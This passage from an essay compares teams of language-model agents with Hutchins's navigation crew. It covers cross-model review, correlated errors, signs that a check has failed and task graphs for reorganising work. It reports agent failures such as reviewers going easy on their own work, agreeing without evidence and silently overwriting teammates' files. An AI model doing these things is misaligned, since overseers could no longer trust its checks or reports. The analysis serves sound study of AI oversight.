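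The ranking tasks are closer to a reviewer's situation. An instance that alone has found a bug is like the expert in those tasks, and if the discussion ends in a vote, the other instances may outvote it.

### Why studies of mixed teams disagree

| Study | How the models communicate | What it counts | Effect of mixing models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song | They don't | Planted errors that at least one reviewer finds | 85 of 150, against 64 for two reviews by the writer's model |
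| Xiang and colleagues | The reviewer rewrites the draft | Programs that pass hidden tests | 21 more or 10 fewer, depending on who reviews |
| Kim and colleagues | They don't | Identical wrong answers when both are wrong | Models from different companies agree far above chance |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Five rounds of shared comments and scores | Flaws in approved code, and bias in scores | The same failures persist |
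| Pappu and colleagues | Four rounds of discussion, then a vote | The team's answer, against its best member | Teams don't reliably match the best member |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. When a study counts every error that any reviewer finds, adding a reviewer can raise the total but never lower it, because false alarms aren't subtracted. When the team must deliver a single program or ranking, someone has to decide which objections are right. Acting on a wrong one can do damage, so a second model may find more errors and still make the result worse.

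Communication also matters. The reviewers in Song never saw each other's findings, so their differences remained until the count. In the other two experiments with teams, the models read each other's views for several rounds, and those views became more alike. Hutchins's simulated networks likewise settled on a shared interpretation when they communicated from the start.

The tasks differ too. Two readers may notice different problems in a document because it can go wrong in many ways, but a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models are more likely to choose the same one. Security flaws seem to fall in between, perhaps because every model learned from much the same insecure code.

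These results are compatible. Models from different companies share many errors but not all, and more of their differences remain when they report separately than when they talk to each other.

### What the name of a role adds

Companies often name one person as accountable for a piece of work. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, gave that label to the chair of a team of models, then to the critic, then to nobody. When the models voted or debated, the software did not use the label, and average scores differed by at most 0.04. Single runs differed by up to 0.17 by chance, because each test had only ten questions.

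In another set-up, the software gave the final write-up to whichever member was labelled accountable. Moving that label from the chair to the critic raised the score on a question-answering test from 0.34 to 0.42, with a gain in each of three repeats. The score rose because a different model, DeepSeek rather than GLM-5.2, now did the final write-up.

Instructions can do more than a role label, because they direct the model's attention. In a small security audit, Song had three models examine two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. When one model took two of these roles, its findings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 15% for two different models in the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, so the low overlap may partly reflect different mistakes.

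A role instruction therefore seems useful when the model knows about a kind of error but wouldn't otherwise look for it. But even a well-chosen role can fail, as the security reviewer did in the experiment with shared comments. The evaluator's position also carries authority. A designer can reproduce that authority by having the software block a merge until the reviewer approves the change, which a prompt alone can't guarantee.

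### A crew is only partly independent

Members of a navigation crew can make the same mistakes as each other too, so it would be unfair to compare these reviewers with a crew of fully independent people. The evaluator learned navigation in the same navy as the plotter, probably from similar manuals, and uses the same chart. Crew members' shared career path lets a plotter guess what a bearing taker did wrong, but it also passes on the same habits. If the whole team learned to trust a buoy that has since drifted, a qualified checker may trust it too.

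Rank can silence a person who sees an error. In the 1977 runway collision at Tenerife, the KLM flight engineer asked whether the other plane had cleared the runway, and the captain continued the take-off. A model instance reviewing work has no career to protect, but models also give in, as the compromises in the ranking tasks show.

Nobody seems to have measured how closely navigators' errors correlate, but forecasting offers a rough comparison. On 568 questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If checkers each missed 10% of errors, and their misses correlated as forecasting errors do, three people at 0.2 would all miss about 2% of errors and three models at 0.77 would all miss nearly 8%. These numbers only illustrate how much the difference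 could matter, because forecasting is a different task from code review.

### Choosing a check

A model can check its own work with the least extra compute by reviewing it in a fresh context, which takes one more call. The measured benefit for finding errors is small and uncertain, but a fresh context removes the cue that makes a model go easy on its own actions. The writer needs a chance to answer the review, in case the reviewer reopens good decisions. A second pass in the same conversation takes about as much compute and made results worse.

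Giving the reviewer different evidence takes more effort. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a system at the company GA technologies that starts three kinds of reviewer, none of which sees the main conversation. One reads only the code, another consults outside sources, and the third reads the company's rules for its own software. A reviewer with the date library's manual open can correct a mistaken belief about leap years that it shares with the writer, but someone has to keep the sources current. The reasoning for this option is stronger than the direct evidence for it, since none of the experiments above varied only the reviewer's sources.

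A different model is worth using as a reviewer when its reviews are at least as good as those of the writer's model, and more so for documents than for code. In Song's main comparison, a different model found 21 more planted errors than a second review by the writer's model, with the same number of calls. Using one also means dealing with a second supplier, more false alarms and the risk that a weaker reviewer will spoil good work. Asking the reviewer for comments instead of a rewritten program should limit that risk, although Xiang and colleagues didn't test this. The reviewers should submit their reports before reading one another's.

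The result of a mechanical test doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. CodeQL found flaws in programs that four reviewers had approved, and it is easy to run again. Like any check written in advance, it finds only what its authors anticipated. The expected values in a test should come from a published calendar or an earlier system that people trust. If the model that treats 2100 as a leap year also writes the test, the test will require a 29 February in that year and the faulty program will pass.

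Using a person as the checker takes a skilled worker away from doing the work itself, as it does on a ship. That person would still have many errors to find, since both reviewers missed 65 of Song's 150 planted errors. But going through the models' findings would be a poor use of their time, because precision is about 30%, so about seven findings in ten match no planted error. The severity labels help little, since the outside models called 70% of their true findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms. The evaluator's example suggests a better use of the person's time. For the spreadsheet export, they could open the finished file and compare one month's total with the figure in the accounts, which perhaps neither instance has seen.

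### Signs that a check has failed

Agreement without new evidence is the clearest warning that a model's check of its own work may be unreliable. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a loop in which a reviewer and a fresh critic with the same full context exchange written reviews until the critic agrees. If both overlook an error, they won't disagree about it, so the loop may finish fastest, even in its first round, where they share a blind spot. A log can show what a reviewer did before agreeing, such as running a test, opening a file the writer hadn't opened or pointing to a particular line. An approval with none of these adds little to the writer's own opinion.

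Another sign is that scores rise from round to round while the work barely changes, which probably means the reviewers are responding to each other. A compromise halfway between two positions is also a sign if neither side has given a reason for the middle. The same is true of a repeat review that raises new objections, fewer of which turn out to be right than before.

A reviewer that approves nearly everything may be reading excellent work or missing errors. Planting errors in the work can show which, but they should be mistakes that the writing model really made and that a test or a customer later exposed. A model asked to invent errors will choose ones it already recognises, so the same model acting as reviewer will seem more reliable than it is.

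## A full comparison: the crew that lost its compass

Crews also reorganise their own work during a job, sometimes without anyone designing the new arrangement. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that lost its gyrocompass to an engineering breakdown while entering a harbour, an incident Hutchins returned to in chapter 8 of *Cognition in the Wild*. If the finding carries over, a team of agents that loses a tool halfway through a job should be able to find a new way to divide the work.

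### The sum behind each bearing

Without the gyrocompass, a bearing taker can only measure the relative bearing, the angle between the ship's bow and the landmark. To draw a line on the chart, the team also has to know which way the bow points, which it reads from a magnetic compass.

The magnetic compass needs two corrections. Deviation is the error caused by the ship's own iron, and it changes with the heading. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is and which the team can read from the chart. Navigators add easterly corrections and subtract westerly ones:

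true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

Suppose the compass reads 285, the deviation is 3 degrees west, the variation is 14 degrees east and the landmark lies 100 degrees clockwise from the bow. The sum is 285 − 3 + 14 + 100 = 396. Subtracting the 360 degrees of a full circle gives the landmark's true bearing, 036. Someone who adds the deviation instead of subtracting it gets 042, which looks just as plausible.

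Each bearing takes three additions or subtractions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine, and the team normally has about three minutes. The team can cut the nine steps to five by first working out the ship's true heading, 285 − 3 + 14 = 296, and then adding each relative bearing to it. Two people can easily share this work, with one keeping the heading up to date and the other adding the relative bearings. But this method saves work only while the ship holds its heading, and a ship entering a harbour may turn often.

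The crew therefore had to work out how to do the sum and how to share it. Hutchins describes a "rather chaotic search", after which the team settled into a new, stable arrangement that looked, in retrospect, like the work of a good designer. The sailors seem to have thought through some of the changes, but the division of mental work came from each sailor adapting to what he saw as the demands of his own task. Hutchins argues that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did. UC San Diego's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, adds that no representation of the team's overall activity guided the changes.

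The evidence comes from one incident on one ship. Hutchins transcribed the conversations in his book from audio recordings, so we can be fairly sure what the sailors said, but a plan that someone kept to himself wouldn't show up in a recording. There was also no second crew that lost its compass and followed a supervisor's plan, so we can't tell whether searching without a plan was faster or slower than following one.

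### What the sailors had to bring

Hutchins's explanation is that people who share a job adjust to each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that the plotter falls behind because he does every sum himself. The recorder, who is waiting for him, might start adding the variation before passing the number on, which leaves the plotter one step fewer. If the recorder then falls behind, the division of work changes again at the next bearing. The changes stop when nobody has a reason to make another.

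This asks several things of the members:

- Understanding: a member must be able to do part of a neighbour's job and recognise when part of it is missing. A summary of Hutchins's paper *The Technology of Team Navigation* lists this kind of overlapping knowledge among its main observations.
- Memory: members must remember how they handled the last bearing, or the search starts again with each one.
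- Learning: they must keep what worked. Hutchins allows that the sailors may have learned the solution once it existed, which would help them in the next breakdown.
- Independence: they must respond differently to the same problem. If everyone started doing sums, nobody would be sighting landmarks.

The setting must also let members see how their changes affect the others and give them enough freedom to change what they do.

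### Looking for the same things in a scaffold

Suppose four instances process a month's invoices in several currencies, and the currency service they all use stops working. A table of daily rates is still available, so an instance can find the date, look up the rate and multiply. Like the crew, the team can still get the right answer, but it now has more steps to divide up.

The instances meet the requirement for understanding. Each can do the conversion or take over another's step, because the same training prepared it for every step. The retriever and the interpreter don't meet the requirement, because they can't take on a new job unless something calls them. The service also has to fail visibly, because if it kept returning last month's rates, the instances might well keep using them.

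The comparison holds for memory, although the scaffold relies on its context and written notes. While the job fits in one context, each instance can read how the team handled the previous invoices. After a reset, it needs a note of the new arrangement, because the software normally reloads each instance's standing instructions, which still describe the old division of labour. Unless the handoff notes override those instructions, a reset could undo the reorganisation, a problem that a relieving officer doesn't have.

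By default, the comparison fails on learning. A team of instances that has worked out a good way to convert currencies by hand will start from nothing next month unless someone saves the method as a skill or rewrites the instructions.

The hardest requirement is probably independence. So far, independence has meant that members miss different errors, but here they need to take different actions. A sailor's post, rank and current task all affect what he does when something goes wrong. Four instances of one model that read the same error message may all start building a conversion table, or may all wait for someone else to do it. Random sampling will sometimes make them act differently. A designer can ensure this more reliably by having the software give each job to the first instance that claims it, so a substitute can meet this requirement too.

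### Teams that choose their own work

These verdicts are predictions, and two recent studies of agent teams bear on them. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) compared teams whose work the experimenters had assigned in advance with teams that chose their own. Each team had one to five instances of a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) and had to complete 20 programming subtasks that together made up a mathematics library, a data analysis or a piece of computer graphics. In some versions, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In others, 16 depended on one another, so agents had to wait for earlier results.

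The median team with assigned work finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. The median team that chose its own work was 0.88 times as fast, so it took about 14% longer than the single agent. Teams with assigned work had a median of 4 failed tests along the way, compared with 19 for teams that chose their own work.

The logs show why. Agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's work. They replaced files a teammate had finished in an earlier round, and they started on functions that depended on code nobody had written yet. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. This looks like the problem of four instances of the same model trying to do the same job, but the study had no mixed teams, so we can't tell whether different models would have helped.

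Letting agents choose their own work did have one advantage. Faster agents could pick up tasks that slower ones hadn't reached, which is a small version of what the sailors did. In a typical round, the average agent therefore waited 1.42 seconds for the slowest one, compared with 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned work.

The assigned teams also had an advantage over the crew, because the experimenters knew every subtask and dependency before the work began. Nobody on the ship had prepared a list of jobs for entering a harbour without a gyrocompass. The comparison therefore probably makes planning in advance look better than it would after a real breakdown.

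### A shared map of the work

A second study gave agents a way to reorganise as they went. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, built a system called LATTE around a shared graph, in which each node is a subtask and each arrow means that one subtask has to wait for another. A subtask is ready when everything it depends on is complete. In each round, the number of workers the software starts is

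min(number of ready subtasks, number of workers)

so with two ready subtasks and four workers, two workers stay inactive.

One instance acts as the lead and drafts the first version of the graph. In a data analysis, the graph might start with a single task, preparing the data. The worker who prepares the data learns what they contain and adds subtasks to the graph. The lead can assign these, or an idle worker can claim one, and the software settles competing claims. If a worker makes no progress for several rounds, the software alerts the lead, which can release the task for someone else. The lead can also order a check of a result it considers risky.

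The study compared this with four other team structures on three tasks: analysing an unfamiliar dataset, fixing bugs in a signal-processing library and extending a text-processing library. Each team had five agents. The study used two models and ran each combination ten times, for 300 trials in total. The table gives averages over the three tasks.

| Team structure | Score | Tokens used | Minutes taken |
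| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph that the team can change | 79.7% | 148,000 | 3.5 |
| Five equal agents with no set structure | 73.9% | 419,000 | 3.7 |
| A lead who assigns work to four workers | 70.1% | 379,000 | 5.9 |
| Graph fixed after planning | 57.6% | 297,000 | 6.0 |
| MetaGPT, a fixed sequence of company roles | 33.9% | 397,000 | 11.5 |

The gap of almost six points between the adaptable graph and the five equal agents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The difference in token use is much clearer, since teams with the graph used about a third as many tokens. Agents overwrote each other's earlier work 4.3 times per trial with the graph and 35.4 times without any structure.

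The fixed graph is the most useful comparison for the compass incident because it resembles a crew that has to keep following its old plan. On debugging, where agents find out what needs doing as they go, the fixed graph scored 44% and the adaptable graph scored 100%. On the library extension, where the agents knew every required function from the start, both scored 40%, but the adaptable graph was faster and cheaper. Being able to reorganise improved the results when the plan was likely to be wrong.

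Agents also used the recovery mechanisms their designers had given them. The lead released stalled work in 36% of trials and ordered a check in 19%, mostly in the harder ones.

This is good evidence that agents can redistribute work during a job, but they did it differently from the crew. According to UC San Diego's guide, the sailors had no representation of what the whole team was doing, and the graph is such a representation. Workers saw only their own subtask and the ones directly before it, so they couldn't follow a struggling neighbour's work as sailors can. The lead and the software had the overview instead. The designers had also decided in advance what kinds of change were possible. An agent could add, claim or release a task, but it couldn't replace the lead or invent a new kind of change. Sailors work within rules too, but nobody had given them a fixed set of ways to divide a calculation.

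The five equal agents in the May study solved every debugging task without a plan and took hardly any longer than the teams with the graph, so agents don't always need as much structure as the March study might suggest. However, they used many tokens and lost a lot of work. It is unclear whether they would settle into a stable arrangement if they worked together longer, as the crew did after its chaotic start. For now, the finding holds with a substitute: a shared record of the work and something that settles competing claims.

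That verdict needs two cautions. Mieczkowski is the first author of both studies, so a test by another group would be valuable. Neither experiment removed a tool partway through a job, and discovering that a task list no longer fits is harder than choosing tasks from it.

### Networks of computers

In the March study, Mieczkowski and colleagues set out to test a rival comparison, between agent teams and groups of computers that share a job. They identify four properties that the two have in common. Each machine or agent has only local information, communicates by messages, works at the same time as the others, and can fail. Engineers have studied the resulting problems for decades, so the comparison provides predictions and often formulas.

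The best known is Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can be split among s workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the most that the team can speed up the job is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With five workers, a job can run at most 3.6 times as fast if it is 90% divisible, 1.7 times if it is 50% divisible, and 1.2 times if it is 20% divisible. The speedups of the teams with assigned work followed this order, but on the most divisible jobs they fell short of the limit, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

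The law also applies to the sailors' sum. In the five-step method, the first two steps give the ship's heading and have to come first, but three people can then each add one relative bearing at the same time. With p = 3/5 of the work shared among s = 3 people, the maximum speedup is 1.67, so the job takes three turns instead of five. A fourth person wouldn't make it any faster, however well the team worked together. Hutchins's account explains how people come to share a calculation, and the formula gives the most time they can save by sharing it.

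The comparison also explains why communication between agents uses so many tokens. If n agents all write to each other, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five agents make 10 pairs and ten make 45. If one of the ten coordinates the others, the team needs only nine links. A sailor can call out a bearing once, and everyone within earshot hears it. In the March study, teams on the most sequential jobs used an average of 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speed-up of 1.13, even with their work assigned in advance.

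Computer networks seem to be a better guide than the crew to agents' speed, cost and collisions. Mieczkowski and colleagues expected teams that chose their own work to have more conflicts and fewer delays from slow members, and found both. Someone reasoning loosely from the compass incident might have expected those teams to divide the work sensibly by themselves. Checking the mechanism's requirements could have revealed the trouble in advance, but I would trust that more if anyone had written the prediction down first.

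The network comparison works less well for the meaning of messages. Mieczkowski and colleagues point out that computers exchange data in fixed formats, while agents write in ordinary language, which a recipient can misread. Theories of computer networks also often assume well-defined failures, such as a machine that stops responding, whereas an agent may fail by sending a fluent message that contains a false figure. Engineers protect networks by repeating work on several machines, but this does little if every copy of an agent makes the same mistake. The crew comparison is still more useful for understanding how a group notices that a figure makes no sense.

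### Organisations adapted to machines

Agent designers also borrow from companies. MetaGPT, the weakest structure in the table, gives its agents the jobs of product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. It is only one design, and the other teams may have suited the three tasks better. Still, its result fits a warning in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) that a system of agents can't simply copy the structure of a human organisation. For example, language models don't stay in their assigned roles as consistently as people do over a long exchange, and a group of them can share a long-term memory in a way that no group of people can.

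Xian and colleagues instead propose taking principles from research on organisations and keeping those that improve an agent system's performance. They write this as a condition. For a system S, a set of tasks T and a performance measure R, a principle H is worth having if

E[R(S; H)] > E[R(S; H₀)]

where E is the average over the tasks and H₀ is the principle the designer would otherwise use. The condition is easy to state, and testing it takes the kind of experiment that compared LATTE with MetaGPT. *Reliable agent engineering* offers arguments and examples rather than such results, so its own suggestions are still hypotheses.

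It contributes most to questions that hardly come up on the ship's bridge, such as who sets a system's goals, who oversees it and who has to answer when it fails. In a company, management sets the goals, contracts shape the incentives and a board oversees the result. In an agent system, the user or provider sets the goals, designers specify the rewards, and the platform's builders handle oversight under applicable regulations. Hutchins's crew didn't have to negotiate any of this before working out the next bearing, because its members already had a common employer, a chain of command and a strong interest in not running aground.

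These questions matter most when a scaffold includes agents from several companies. Suppose the invoice agent asks a bank's agent for exchange rates and gets the wrong ones. Xian and colleagues would hold the provider responsible when its tool fails, and the agent responsible when it chooses a bad provider. In practice, this divides responsibility between the companies that run the agents.

Xian and colleagues expect providers to share as little information as suits their business, so providers may also limit what their agents reveal. On the ship, the recorder could help the plotter because he could see what was holding the plotter up, but the invoice agent might only learn that the bank's agent hasn't replied. The compass incident doesn't show how a team would reorganise if some members had reasons to hide their work.

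Research on organisations also shows that adaptable systems tend to be harder to monitor. Xian and colleagues distinguish the effort of monitoring a system from the effort of changing it. A fixed workflow that turns text into spreadsheet rows is easy to monitor because it repeats the same few actions, but hard to adapt because a new task means replacing most of its parts. An assistant that customers can ask about many kinds of booking falls in between on both. The scaffold that is easiest to check may therefore cope worst with losing a tool. A navigation crew avoids some of this trade-off because its routine is as repetitive as any workflow, but its members can do something else when the routine breaks down.

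They also list principles from organisations that work safely under dangerous conditions, such as paying attention to small failures and letting the person with the most knowledge decide in a crisis, whatever their rank. The second seems particularly relevant to agents, since teams of models tend to compromise with their best member rather than defer to it. It may be hard to apply, because the software must first identify the best member.

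### A test that would separate the three

As a test, a designer could switch off the currency service a third of the way through the invoices. If the designer knew how much of the extra work could be divided, Amdahl's law would give the shortest time in which the team could finish. The organisational comparison would raise the questions of who may approve figures that the agents converted by hand and who is liable if they are wrong. The boldest prediction comes from the crew comparison, which is that agents who can see each other's work will settle into a new division of labour even if nobody plans one.

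To test it, the designer could run the job with three teams: one with a fixed plan, one with a graph it can change, and one with only messages and shared files. The designer could measure how accurate the finished invoices are, how many collisions occur in each round, and how many rounds pass before the agents stop swapping tasks. If the third team's collisions fall steadily and its agents stop swapping tasks, they have done something close to what the sailors did. If the collisions continue until the last invoice, the agents need the graph.
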